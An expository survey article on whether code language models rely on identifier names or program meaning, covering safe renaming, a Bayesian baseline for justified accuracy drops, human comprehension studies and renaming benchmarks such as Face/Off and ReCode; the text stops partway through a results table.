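# Do Code Language Models Follow Names or Meaning? What Renaming Experiments Can and Cannot Show

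## What renaming changes in a program and what it leaves alone

A code language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of programs and prose to predict how a text continues. Programmers use these models to write functions from a description, finish half-written code and explain existing code. Much of a program's text consists of identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions, parameters and classes. If a programmer replaces each identifier throughout the program with a different gardening term, the program runs exactly as before.

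Language models often do worse on the renamed version of a program. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict programs' output, which depends only on how the code behaves. Accuracy fell after renaming on both of their collections of programs, from 85.7% to 76.1% on one, and they concluded that models rely on memorised naming patterns. The size of the effect varies widely between models, though. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found that one renaming lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than twenty points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about one.

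Before anyone can say what such a drop means, it helps to be exact about what the renaming did to the program.

### One function under four sets of names

This Python function counts the vowels in a piece of text:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

It starts a counter at zero, goes through the text one character at a time, adds one whenever the character is among the five in the quoted string, and returns the count. For "planet" it returns 2.

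Neutral placeholders, which have almost no descriptive content, give this version:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        if var2 in "aeiou":
            var1 += 1
    return var1
```

Unrelated names are real words from some other subject:

```python
def harbour(piano):
    glacier = 0
    for invoice in piano:
        if invoice in "aeiou":
            glacier += 1
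    return glacier
```

Misleading names suggest a specific wrong behaviour:

```python
def count_consonants(word):
    consonants = 0
    for consonant in word:
        if consonant in "aeiou":
            consonants += 1
    return consonants
```

All four return 2 for "planet". Someone who trusted the names in the last version and skipped the fourth line would answer 4.

Researchers make these versions in different ways, which matters when comparing results. Le and colleagues used placeholders such as `var1`, unrelated medical terms such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. They also tried meaningless strings of similar-looking characters, which are hard to tell apart. Spiess and colleagues drew replacements from 50 popular Python projects and favoured the most frequent ones, so their names are familiar but out of place. Shen,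 Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming framework called Face/Off, took their misleading names from another program picked at random. That program will sometimes do something similar to the original, or something so different that its names don't mislead, so in practice unrelated and misleading names are not always distinct.

### When a renaming is safe

The scope of a name is the part of a program where it refers to one particular thing. In the example, the scope of `text` is the body of `count_vowels`, so another function in the same file can use `text` for something else. A consistent renaming replaces an identifier throughout its scope with one new name that doesn't clash with another, so the program behaves as before. This is called alpha-renaming, after a rule of the lambda calculus, a small formal language that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s to describe functions. OpenDSA's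 textbook *Complete Catalog* explains that the rule holds because a variable of this sort "is just a placeholder for a value".

The condition about clashes is easy to break. Suppose the programmer had stored the five vowels in a constant called `VOWELS`, outside the function, and somebody then renamed the parameter `text` to `VOWELS` as well:

```python
VOWELS = "aeiou"

def count_vowels(VOWELS):
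    total = 0
    for letter in VOWELS:
        if letter in VOWELS:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A Python name refers to whatever the nearest enclosing scope assigns to it, according to the Python documentation's *Execution model*. In the test `letter in VOWELS`, the name `VOWELS` now refers to the parameter instead of the constant. Every letter of a word is in that word, so the function returns the word's length, which is 6 for "planet", and gives no error message. This accident is called name capture. Paulson's (2024) *Introduction to the λ-calculus* gives the risk of capture as a reason why the calculus needs a renaming rule.

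Even a renaming without clashes can alter behaviour if something outside the renamed stretch depends on the old name. Python lets a caller label its arguments, as in `count_vowels(text="planet")`. Renaming the parameter without updating that call makes the call fail. The Python documentation recommends declaring parameters in a way that forbids such labels, so that a later change of name doesn't break existing calls. Programs can also look things up by a name stored as a string, which is called reflection. In the example in Real Python's *getattr()*, the expression `getattr(jane, "age")` fetches the attribute `age` of an object. If a tool renames the attribute but not the string, the lookup produces an error. Names that belong to an external library must also stay unchanged, because the library still uses the old ones.

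The exception that most directly affects experiments is that a benchmark's tests call the function by name. If the code now defines `func0` and the test still calls `count_vowels`, a correct solution scores zero, and the drop in score has nothing to do with the model. Shen and colleagues guarded against this by changing the test's entry point to match the new name.

They also excluded cases where names affect behaviour at run time, and they compared the structure of each program before and after renaming to confirm that only identifiers differed. Spiess and colleagues ran the renamed code on the original input and checked that the output matched. Neither check is sufficient alone. The captured version above has the same structure as a correct one, and it returns the right answer, 5, on the input "aeiou". A reliable tool therefore also checks that each use of a name still refers to the same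 definition, as Shen and colleagues did in one of their control experiments.

With those precautions, renaming is an unusually clean experimental edit. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, but Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* that a purely syntactic analysis can decide whether two programs differ only by a consistent renaming. Their one reservation for Python is reflection, which they consider rare for the built-in functions they studied.

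### What "semantics" refers to

Researchers describe consistent renaming as "semantics-preserving", and in the same literature they often conclude that models fail to grasp semantics. "Semantics" has at least three meanings in these discussions, and calling the vowel counter with capitals, as in `count_vowels("APPLE")`, shows the difference between them.

The function returns 0 because none of those characters is in the string "aeiou". That is its program semantics, meaning what the program does when it runs. The English word "vowels" covers capital letters too, so going by what the words in the code mean, the answer should be 2. The function alone does not show what the programmer intended. Failing to count capitals may be a bug, or another part of the system may convert all text to lower case first.

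Consistent renaming preserves a program's semantics, but it replaces the meanings of the words in the names and removes much of the evidence about what the programmer intended. Le and colleagues use "semantics" in two senses when they call one of their "semantics-preserving" transformations "misleading semantics". The first phrase refers to behaviour and the second to words, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader has to notice the change in sense.

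*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having a formal channel that specifies execution and a natural-language channel of identifiers and comments for human readers. The computer uses only the formal channel, which has exactly one possible interpretation for any given program. Human readers usually make an informed guess at the intended meaning from the available cues instead of executing the code mentally. If a function is correctly named `quicksort`, for example, they don't need to step through the algorithm. Familiar code structure also helps, so renaming makes the guess harder but not always impossible. Most readers of English could still guess what `func0` does from the string "aeiou".

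### Lexical cues and syntactic cues

Python first splits a program's text into basic units, which the Python documentation classifies as identifiers, keywords, literals (such as `0` and `"aeiou"`), operators and delimiters. It then groups these units into a syntax tree according to the rules of its grammar. For the vowel counter, the top of the tree is a function definition, which contains an assignment, a loop and a return statement. The loop contains a condition, and the condition contains an addition.

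A consistent renaming swaps one identifier for another and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The syntax trees for `count_vowels`, `func0`, `harbour` and `count_consonants` therefore have the same branches in the same order and differ only in the labels at the identifier positions. Renaming changes lexical cues, which are the information in the ordinary meaning of the words, but keeps syntactic cues, which are the information in the grammatical structure. If a model does worse after renaming, that shows it is sensitive to lexical cues but shows nothing about syntax in the strict sense.

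The renaming results alone are not enough to establish that models are more sensitive to syntactic cues than to semantics. Three small edits to the vowel counter show how much more evidence that claim would need.

| Edit | Words in the names | Syntax tree | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `letter` becomes `invoice` throughout | changed | same apart from labels | same |
| `total += 1` becomes `total = total + 1` | same | changed | same |
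| `in "aeiou"` becomes `not in "aeiou"` | same | same apart from one operator | changed |

The claim compares the second row with the third, but a renaming experiment covers only the first row. Spiess and colleagues also made edits of the second kind, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, but those leave behaviour unchanged too.

If "syntactic" loosely means everything on the surface of the code, including names, then renaming does show that surface form has an effect. But the comparison is still incomplete, because an experiment that never changes what a program does cannot show how strongly a model responds to such a change. It is also hard to judge "more sensitive" from two accuracy figures, because a model should respond to some changes and not to others. In the first two rows, the correct output stays the same, so ideally the model's answer does too. In the third row, the correct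 output for "planet" goes from 2 to 4, so the model should change its answer.

### How a model processes code

A language model does not receive the syntax tree. It receives a sequence of tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list of many thousands. These are not Python's own units: `count_vowels` is a single identifier to Python, while a model's vocabulary might divide it into `count`, `_v` and `owels`, and a new name may divide into more pieces or fewer. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

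p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network to assign high probability to the text in its training data. This objective doesn't require the network to treat programs that behave alike in the same way. `count_vowels` and `harbour` do the same thing when run, but their token sequences are quite different. The string "aeiou" is likely to appear within a few lines after `def count_vowels(text):` but not after `def harbour(piano):`.

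This kind of prediction works well on code because people write code in repetitive ways, which researchers call its naturalness. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that code is roughly two to five bits more predictable than ordinary prose, across five programming languages, three human languages and several types of model. Each bit halves the effective number of options, so code has 4 to 32 times fewer plausible candidates at each step. This is surprising because programmers constantly invent identifiers, which gives code a larger vocabulary than prose.

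Simpler grammar may be part of the reason, but Casalnuovo and colleagues argue that it cannot be the whole reason. Programmers could write `1+i` as easily as `i+1`, but they settle on a few conventional forms. When they write a loop for a given purpose, they tend to structure it in a certain way and use certain words for the variables, so particular structures and names occur together. Renaming breaks up that pairing. The structure is still ordinary and the new names may be too, but the combination has rarely, if ever, appeared in a model's training data.

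### The tasks, and how researchers score them

In code generation, the model gets a description of what a function should do, usually with the function's first line, and writes the body. In code completion, it gets the beginning of the code and writes the rest. Shen and colleagues used a strict form of completion that gave the model the first line and part of the body but no English description. The usual score for both tasks is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves with a single generated program, as judged by running tests on it. Pass@3 counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model in their main set assigned to two candidate function bodies, one right and one wrong, rather than having the models write code.

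In execution prediction, the model gets a complete program and an input, and states the output. The standard benchmark is CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The score is the share of correct answers, which Spiess and colleagues treat as equivalent to pass@1. Predicting output is a different skill from writing software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment with a model called CWM, in which adding step-by-step records of running programs to the training data raised the output prediction score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, the same addition made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (18.4% against 18.6%).

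The tasks also differ in which meaning of the code they test. Execution prediction has one right answer, which the program semantics determine. Function summarization, another common task, is scored against a description that a person wrote, so it depends largely on intention. Generation and completion depend on both, because tests check behaviour but whoever wrote them had a purpose in mind, and the model has to infer that purpose from the context it is given. The full code of `func0` is enough to work out that `func0("planet")` returns 2, but nobody could tell from `def func0(var0):` and `var1 = 0` alone that the missing lines should count vowels.

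## How large a drop the lost information would justify

A model that fails to write the vowel counter from the first two lines of `func0` hasn't misread anything, because renaming removed the evidence that the function should count vowels. Shen and colleagues look for what they call lexical overemphasis, a disproportionate sensitivity to names, and they don't expect people or models to ignore names entirely. Judging whether a sensitivity is disproportionate requires a baseline, and the natural one is a reader who draws exactly the right conclusions from whatever the prompt contains.

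### The ideal reader

A prompt consists of the names, N, and everything else, R, which includes the structure of the code, any numbers and strings in it, and the English description if there is one. The correct answer is G. In code generation, G is the behaviour that the tests check, so two programs that behave alike count as the same answer. In execution prediction, G is the output.

The ideal reader is imaginary. It knows how common each kind of program is and how programmers usually name and describe each kind, and it can calculate for as long as it likes. It weighs each possible answer g by Bayes' rule:

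P(g | N, R) = P(g) × P(N, R | g) / P(N, R)

The probability of an answer after reading the prompt is proportional to how common that answer was to begin with, times how likely such a prompt would be if that answer were the right one. The reader then gives the most probable answer. Its chance of being right on one prompt is therefore the largest of these probabilities, and its accuracy on a set of tasks is the average of that largest value. The justified drop is the difference that the names make to this average:

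justified drop = E[max P(g | N, R)] − E[max P(g | R)]

E is the average over tasks, and max is the largest value over all answers. The result is never negative, because a reader who has the names can always ignore them. If a model's performance drops by more than this on the same tasks, lost information can't explain the whole drop. A smaller drop doesn't prove that the model reads code well, because a model that made poor use of the names would lose little without them.

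Information theory has a measure of what names add once the rest of the prompt is known, called conditional mutual information:

I(G; N | R) = H(G | R) − H(G | N, R)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits. If the names add no information, the justified drop in accuracy is zero. If they add a little, the justified drop is small. Pinsker's inequality implies that it can't exceed √(0.35 × I), where I is the information the names add, in bits, so names that add 0.02 bits justify a drop of at most about 8 percentage points. Names can also add information without justifying any drop, because they may only make the reader surer of an answer it would have given anyway.

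### A sum or a count

Suppose a programmer has stopped halfway through the last line of this function:

```python
def count_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            total +=
```

The function counts the positive numbers if the missing piece is `1` and adds them up if it is `n`. The name `count_positive` points to `1`, while `sum_positive` would have pointed to `n`. With neutral placeholders, both remain possible.

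The following numbers are invented. Out of 100 functions that begin this way, 60 are sums and 40 are counts, and programmers give 95% of each kind the matching name. Without the names, the best policy is always to answer "sum", which is right 60% of the time. With the names, a function called `count_positive` really is a count with probability

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.41 ≈ 93%

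The same calculation for `sum_positive` gives a probability of about 97% that the function computes a sum. So the reader should follow the name each time, and will be right in 95 cases out of 100. Losing the names justifies a drop of 35 points, so a model that fell from 95% to 60% on these tasks would still be performing optimally. The names add about 0.69 bits of information.

If the reader also has a loosely worded description that points to the right one of the two in 90% of cases, with errors unrelated to those in the names, it can score 90% without the names. With them it scores 95%, because in this example it should still follow the name when the name and description disagree. The justified drop is now only 5 points. A precise description, such as "return how many of the numbers are greater than zero", might be right 99% of the time. The reader should then follow the description whatever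 the function is called, so it scores 99% with or without the names and the justified drop is zero.

In the final case, the missing piece is filled in and the task is to give the output on `[3, -1, 4]`. The answer is 2 if the line reads `total += 1` and 7 if it reads `total += n`. The program and its input completely determine the output, so H(G | R) and the justified drop are both zero, and this result doesn't depend on any invented number.

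How large a drop is justified depends on whether the code is complete. Shen and colleagues point out that a snippet may call functions defined elsewhere, so that its text alone doesn't establish what it does and the names of those functions are legitimate evidence. They leave such names unchanged in their standard test. In a separate control on type inference, they found smaller naming effects where nearby code was enough to recover the answer. Their completion test, which has no English description, is more like the half-written loop, so some of the drop there may be justified.

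### When the names mislead

A misleading name gives the reader false evidence, whereas `func0` only removes evidence. Suppose an experimenter swaps the two names in the same 100 functions, so that `sum_positive` becomes `count_positive` and vice versa. A reader who doesn't know about the swap will still trust the names as much as is justified in ordinary code. The last column shows how often this reader would be right.

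| What the prompt contains besides names | Without names | With ordinary names | Justified drop | With swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-written loop | 60% | 95% | 35 points | 5% |
| Loop and loose description | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 5% |
| Loop and precise description | 99% | 99% | 0 | 99% |
| Whole program and an input | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

In the first two rows, the reader's score falls by 90 points, to far below what it would be with no names at all. The reader has made no reasoning error, because it followed evidence that is right 95% of the time in its experience. In the last two rows, the same reader trusts names just as much but loses nothing, because the other evidence outweighs the name. So a model that follows a misleading name has clearly made an error only if the rest of the prompt was enough to determine the answer.

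How much a reader should trust names depends on how reliable they are. In the half-written loop, following the name `count_positive` is worthwhile only if names are right more than 60% of the time. Below that, the reader does better by always answering "sum". Real names are often poor. *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025) surveyed research scientists, of whom 32 said that names sometimes led them into misunderstandings or errors, 18 said "often", and seven said "rarely" or "never". These answers don't measure an error rate, but they suggest that a sensible reader would check names against the code where it can.

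### Readers with limited time

Unlike the ideal reader, actual readers can put only limited effort into checking. Take a function that sorts a list by comparing every pair of numbers. For a list of eight, tracing the code means following 28 comparisons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gets each step right 99% of the time and that any mistake makes the answer wrong. The reader will trace the whole run correctly with probability 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. If the function is called `sort_ascending`, the reader can instead write the eight numbers in order, which takes eight steps and succeeds about 92% of the time. Renaming the function would lower this reader's accuracy by 17 points, even though the reader understands every operation in the program and the justified drop is zero.

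Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal version of this idea. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's classical theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to carry out, and define the remaining uncertainty H_V as the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that any rule in V can achieve. If V contains every possible rule, this reduces to Shannon's entropy. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to what one source adds beyond another, so that its formula, applied to names, becomes

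usable information in the names = H_V(G | R) − H_V(G | R, N)

For the sorting function, this quantity can be well above zero even though the classical one is exactly zero. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another, depending on their computing resources.

It is therefore risky to infer from a drop in accuracy after renaming that a model doesn't understand the code. The drop shows that the model was using the names, but not that it had nothing else to use. The accuracy that remains is better evidence of whether it did. On one collection, the models that Le and colleagues tested still predicted about three quarters of outputs correctly after renaming, which is hard to reconcile with having no grasp of execution, even if some outputs are easy to guess.

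Limited effort could be used to excuse any result, however, so the explanation needs to yield testable predictions. If slips in tracing cause the drop, the drop should grow with the number of steps in the program and shrink when the model has room to write out its working. In the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, the renaming that hurt GPT-5.2's performance barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's, so whatever held GPT-5.2 back was not a limit shared by all language models.

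The formula also doesn't match the usual experiment. It compares the best rule for prompts with names against the best rule for prompts without them, and these may be different rules. A renaming experiment normally tests one model, trained on ordinary code, in both conditions. The model's performance can therefore drop because the renamed code is unfamiliar, as well as because usable information has been lost.

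### How people cope without the names

Programmers also have a limited capacity to process code, and researchers have studied for years how renaming variables affects them. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from widely used libraries. They hid the name of every method. Some developers saw the original variable names. The others started with single letters in place of all variable names, then got the original names back in two stages, with either the parameters (the method's inputs) or the local variables first.

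For three of the methods, the names made a large difference to the time people needed:

| Method | Original names | Starting from single letters |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |

The figures on the right probably understate the difficulty, since the developers recovered names along the way. Participants rated parameter names as more helpful than local variable names in 79% of cases. In `reverse`, which reverses part of an array, all six people who began with single-letter names overlooked that the end position was excluded from the range. A `-1` in the code implied this, so the parameter name `endIndexExclusive` was logically redundant, but these professional developers noticed the exclusion only after they saw the name.

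The other three methods showed no significant advantage for the original names, and Avidan and Feitelson blame the names. In `replaceChars`, which swaps individual characters, two of the four developers with the original names thought it replaced one whole string with another. Everyone who had started with single-letter names got it right. In `abbreviateMiddle`, the programmer had named a number `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone in the single-letter group succeeded. The researchers had not picked these methods for their bad names. With nine participants the timings are rough, but the errors show that names in real code misled some developers who trusted them, even though they could read the whole method.

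Larger experiments mostly find that good names help, though usually by less. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) had 128 participants read up to twelve functions and describe each from memory. On a scale where 5 meant correct, the descriptions averaged 3.10 for single letters, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.91 for full words. Only three of the functions showed a statistically significant difference when analysed individually. Single letters did no harm for the sorting algorithm quicksort, apparently because people recognised it from its structure. The ideal reader would predict this, since names matter less where the rest of the code identifies the program.

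Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, timed 72 professional C# developers as they looked for faults. The developers found faults in the program's logic about 19% faster when variable names were full words than when they were letters or abbreviations. A comment above the code explained what each variable stood for, so the shorter names removed hardly any information. But developers went back to the comment more often when the names were shorter, which slowed them down. Names made no significant difference to finding syntax errors such as a missing bracket, which a reader can find without knowing what the code is for.

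In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (2018), Schankin, Berger and colleagues found the same pattern with 88 Java developers, who located logical faults about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. Only the more experienced developers benefited, whereas in the study by Lawrie and colleagues, uninformative names did more harm to people less comfortable with the programming languages. The two comparisons differ because Schankin and colleagues' short names were mostly real words like `input` and `result`, which already give a novice some information.

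Some experiments find no effect. Wilson (2021), in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, cites two results from 2017 alongside that of Hofmeister and colleagues. One found no difference between abbreviations and full words, and the other found that single-letter variables did not reduce comprehension. But names can also matter more than structure. *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato and colleagues, 2014) reports five experiments in which students tried to understand or attack disguised Java programs. Renaming hampered their attacks more than a complicated change that adds conditions whose outcome is fixed but hard to see.

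These tasks lack the exact baseline that execution prediction has, because explaining a method or finding its fault depends partly on what the programmer intended. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the results of running code, and collected 600 answers across several kinds of altered code. The students got 40.5% of answers right with the original variable names, 1.8 points less with uninformative names and 2.4 points less with misleading ones. Each percentage is based on little more than a hundred answers, so chance alone could easily produce differences this large.

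The averages combine opposite results from the two programming languages. Uninformative names cut accuracy from 43% to 21% in JavaScript, while accuracy in Python rose from 38% to 53%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names may have encouraged hasty guesses. That is possible, but each Python group had only around 60 answers, so the rise could also be due to chance. They had also replaced the function name with `myFunct` in the otherwise unaltered code, so even their baseline lacked the most informative name.

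The effect on time was clearer. Students took 140 seconds on average with the unaltered code and about a minute longer with the altered versions. With misleading names, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, which would make sense if students got the answer right by checking the name against the code. People can make up for much of the lost information by working longer, but a model that has to answer immediately can't, so it may give a wrong answer where a person would only need another minute.

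## What renaming does to code generation

Names matter least to the ideal reader when the prompt also describes the task fully in English. The first renaming experiments on code generation kept that description, but scores still fell.

### Renaming with the description in place

Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2022), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, changed one name in each problem. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems published in 2021, and MBPP, a set of 974 problems for beginners. Each prompt contained the function's first line, an English description and a few examples of inputs and outputs. They replaced the function's name with `func` in both the first line and the examples, and left the description unchanged. Scores fell by an average of 19% of their original value. Other replacements, such as `action` and `XYZ`,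 gave the same results, so the drop wasn't specific to the word `func`.

These are some of the pass@1 scores, for models from 2022 or earlier:

| Model | HumanEval, original name | HumanEval, `func` | MBPP, original name | MBPP, `func` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (second version) | 49.4% | 44.5% | 60.1% | 57.9% |
| CodeGen-Mono 6B | 26.1% | 18.2% | 42.3% | 24.0% |
| Bloom 176B | 16.4% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 15.1% |
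| InCoder 6B | 15.2% | 11.6% | 19.4% | 14.8% |

Codex, OpenAI's code model and the strongest of the group, lost the smallest share of its score.

Mouselinos and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation. They argue that the model recognises a function name and reproduces code it saw under a similar name in training. But a function name also summarises the task, and a model could be using it that way. They also removed parts of the rest of the prompt. For Codex on HumanEval, replacing the name lowered the score by 4.9 points with the full prompt, 7.3 points when the examples were missing, and 12.9 points when the description had lost its keywords. The ideal reader would show much the same pattern, because a name is more informative when there is less other evidence, but so would a model that falls back on memory when the description is unclear. The weaker models don't show this pattern.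 CodeGen's drop shrank as the prompt got shorter, perhaps because its score was already so low.

Smaller changes to function names do little harm. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced typing errors, swapped words for synonyms and changed `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`, again with the description in place. The largest model tested, CodeGen-Mono 16B, solved 40.7% of MBPP problems with the original names. It solved between 38.4% and 41.2% under each of the six kinds of change, even though a problem counted as solved only if the model succeeded on every randomly altered version, of which there were up to five. When success was required under all six kinds of change at once, the score fell to 27.9%. Most of that drop came from the scoring rule, since no single kind of change lowered the score by more than 2.3 points.

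ReCode's largest drops come from the same rule, under which a problem counted only if the model solved every altered version. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the models the description plus the first half of a correct solution, then altered the code. CodeGen-Mono 16B's score fell from 57.1% to 3.8% on MBPP and from 54.9% to 15.9% on HumanEval, and they concluded that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. Three of the alterations renamed the most frequent variable, either to a name suggested by CodeBERT (a small model trained on code), to `VAR_0`, or to a random mix of letters and digits. The others inserted code that never runs, swapped the two sides of an operation, or exchanged `for` and `while` loops. Because the scores combine all of these changes, they don't show the effect of renaming alone. They don't isolate sensitivity to syntax either, since renaming a variable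 doesn't change the syntax tree.

Programming exercises often name variables in their descriptions, as in "given a rectangle of width W and height H". In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) renamed such variables in introductory exercises from the website Aizu Online Judge. They had Codex write 20 programs for each problem and measured the share that passed hidden tests.

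| New variable names in the description | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long random identifiers | 10 | 54.9% | 34.0% |
| The same names, swapped around | 9 | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| `a`, `b`, `c` and so on | 10 | 54.6% | 42.0% |

All three drops are statistically significant, though ten problems is a small sample. Lost information doesn't explain them well, because the exercise still specified the same task. The random identifiers were also awkward to handle, at about 20 tokens each, and Codex mostly avoided them. Only 10% of its programs used the description's names when these were random strings, compared with 73% when they were ordinary letters. But `a` and `b` are short and very common, and the drop with them was still almost 13 points.

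Shirafuji and colleagues gave several models the same problems in five layouts and found that the results of the newer models they tested varied less with layout. Codex solved between 30.9% and 39.9%, while a March 2023 version of ChatGPT solved between 88.6% and 90.1%. They tested renamed variables only on Codex, so their results don't show that the newer models were less sensitive to names.

### Half-written functions without a description

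Shen and colleagues' Face/Off framework, from September 2026, allows a more direct comparison between removing the meaning of names and replacing it with a wrong one. Every program appears with its original names and in three renamed versions:

- **Near-synonyms.** CodeBERT supplies alternatives with a similar meaning. Shen and colleagues didn't search for the alternatives that would do most damage to the model under test, as attacks on code models often do.
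- **Neutral placeholders.** These are names like `func0` and `var0`.
- **Borrowed names.** These are the misleading names taken from another program. The tool matches them up by type and order, so that a function gets a function's name and the first variable gets the name of the first variable in the other program.

Shen and colleagues compared syntax trees, updated the tests' entry point, and applied each renaming to the whole solution, including the part they withheld from the model.

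For the completion test they took HumanEval problems with reasonably long solutions and cut each solution at a random point, making sure that at least one identifier appeared on either side of the cut. The model received the part before the cut, without the English description, and had to write the rest. All four models date from 2024. These are their pass@1 scores:

| Model | Original names | Near-synonyms | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
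|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholders changed scores very little. Three models lost between 1.6 and 4.3 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gained 3.2. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and this test used a subset, so even the largest of these differences is at most about seven problems, which could be due to chance. Borrowed names lowered every model's score by at least 11 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's by almost 29. As a share of the original score, the losses were about 17% for the two GPT models and 33–34% for the other two.

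Placeholders also remove descriptive names, but they didn't cause much of this damage, so wrong information in the names evidently does more harm here than missing information.

The near-synonym results support the same conclusion, and they are the most surprising in the table. All four models scored lower with near-synonyms than with placeholders. On average, near-synonyms lowered the original scores by 7.6 points and placeholders lowered them by 1.7. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that a near-synonym brings its own associations. A word can be close in meaning to the original and still suggest a different program. In the half-written loop discussed earlier, changing `count_positive` to `sum_positive` would look like a mild edit, but it would change which ending is most likely.

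Borrowed names can also cause a technical problem that placeholders can't. If the other program has a variable called `sum` or `max`, using that name hides Python's built-in function, and a continuation that calls the built-in will crash. Comparing syntax trees doesn't catch this, but a tool can avoid it by rejecting such names. These crashes are unlikely to explain a loss of 20 or 30 points, but they could explain a few failures, and anyone repeating the experiment should check for them.

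### How much of this drop is justified

Face/Off's completion test removes the description, so the names become part of the specification and some loss from renaming is justified. The loss with placeholders is the fair comparison for that justified loss, because placeholders remove information without adding false clues. Nobody has worked out how large the justified loss is for these problems, but the models lost at most 4.3 points, which is too little to suggest that they relied on names more than they should have.

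The models may have lost so little for several reasons. Shen and colleagues point out that names make up a fairly small part of the prompt, and that the numbers, operations and flow of data all remain. The prompts may also include examples. Shen and colleagues describe the input as the function's first line and partial body, but the prompt they illustrate also shows an example input and its output. The models may also remember HumanEval, which had been public for about three years when they were released, and Shen and colleagues warn that this may have contaminated their results. A model that recognises a problem from its structure can solve it without the names, but might lose much more on code it has never seen.

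Missing information can't explain why the models do worse with borrowed names than with placeholders, because the two versions of a prompt are the same apart from the names. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 89.4% of problems with placeholders but only 57.5% with borrowed names, a gap of 32 points. The gap is 17 points for Llama 3 and about 10 for each of the GPT models. Something about the borrowed names themselves must be responsible, and the obvious candidate is their meaning.

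This still doesn't prove that the models were wrong to follow the swapped names, since even the ideal reader follows them when the rest of the prompt doesn't settle the question.

The prompt that Shen and colleagues illustrate, though, contained enough information to work out the task without relying on the names. The function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of the numbers from their mean. The prompt gives the first step, dividing the sum of the numbers by how many there are, and its example shows that `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0]` should produce 1.0. The mean is 2.5, and the distances of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 average 1.0. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function correctly when the names were placeholders. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that returns the difference between the number of even and odd values, which is 0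 for the example instead of the required 1.0.

One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that at least some of the drop comes from outputs that are wrong by any standard. In tests on other tasks, Shen and colleagues also found that outputs shifted towards the meaning of the borrowed names.

### Names in worked examples

Programmers often include existing code in a prompt as an example for the model. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2026, first posted August 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues renamed the variables in such examples and left the task unchanged.

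Half of their study used 362 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Solutions to similar problems turned out not to help the models, so for the renaming tests Li and colleagues supplied a correct solution to the very problem that the model had to solve. Their prompt template introduces the example as the answer to another question that uses a similar algorithm. The model therefore has to notice that the code fits the task, after which it could simply copy it. These are the pass@1 scores for Python:

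| Variable names in the example | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 86.5% | 98.6% | 63.5% |
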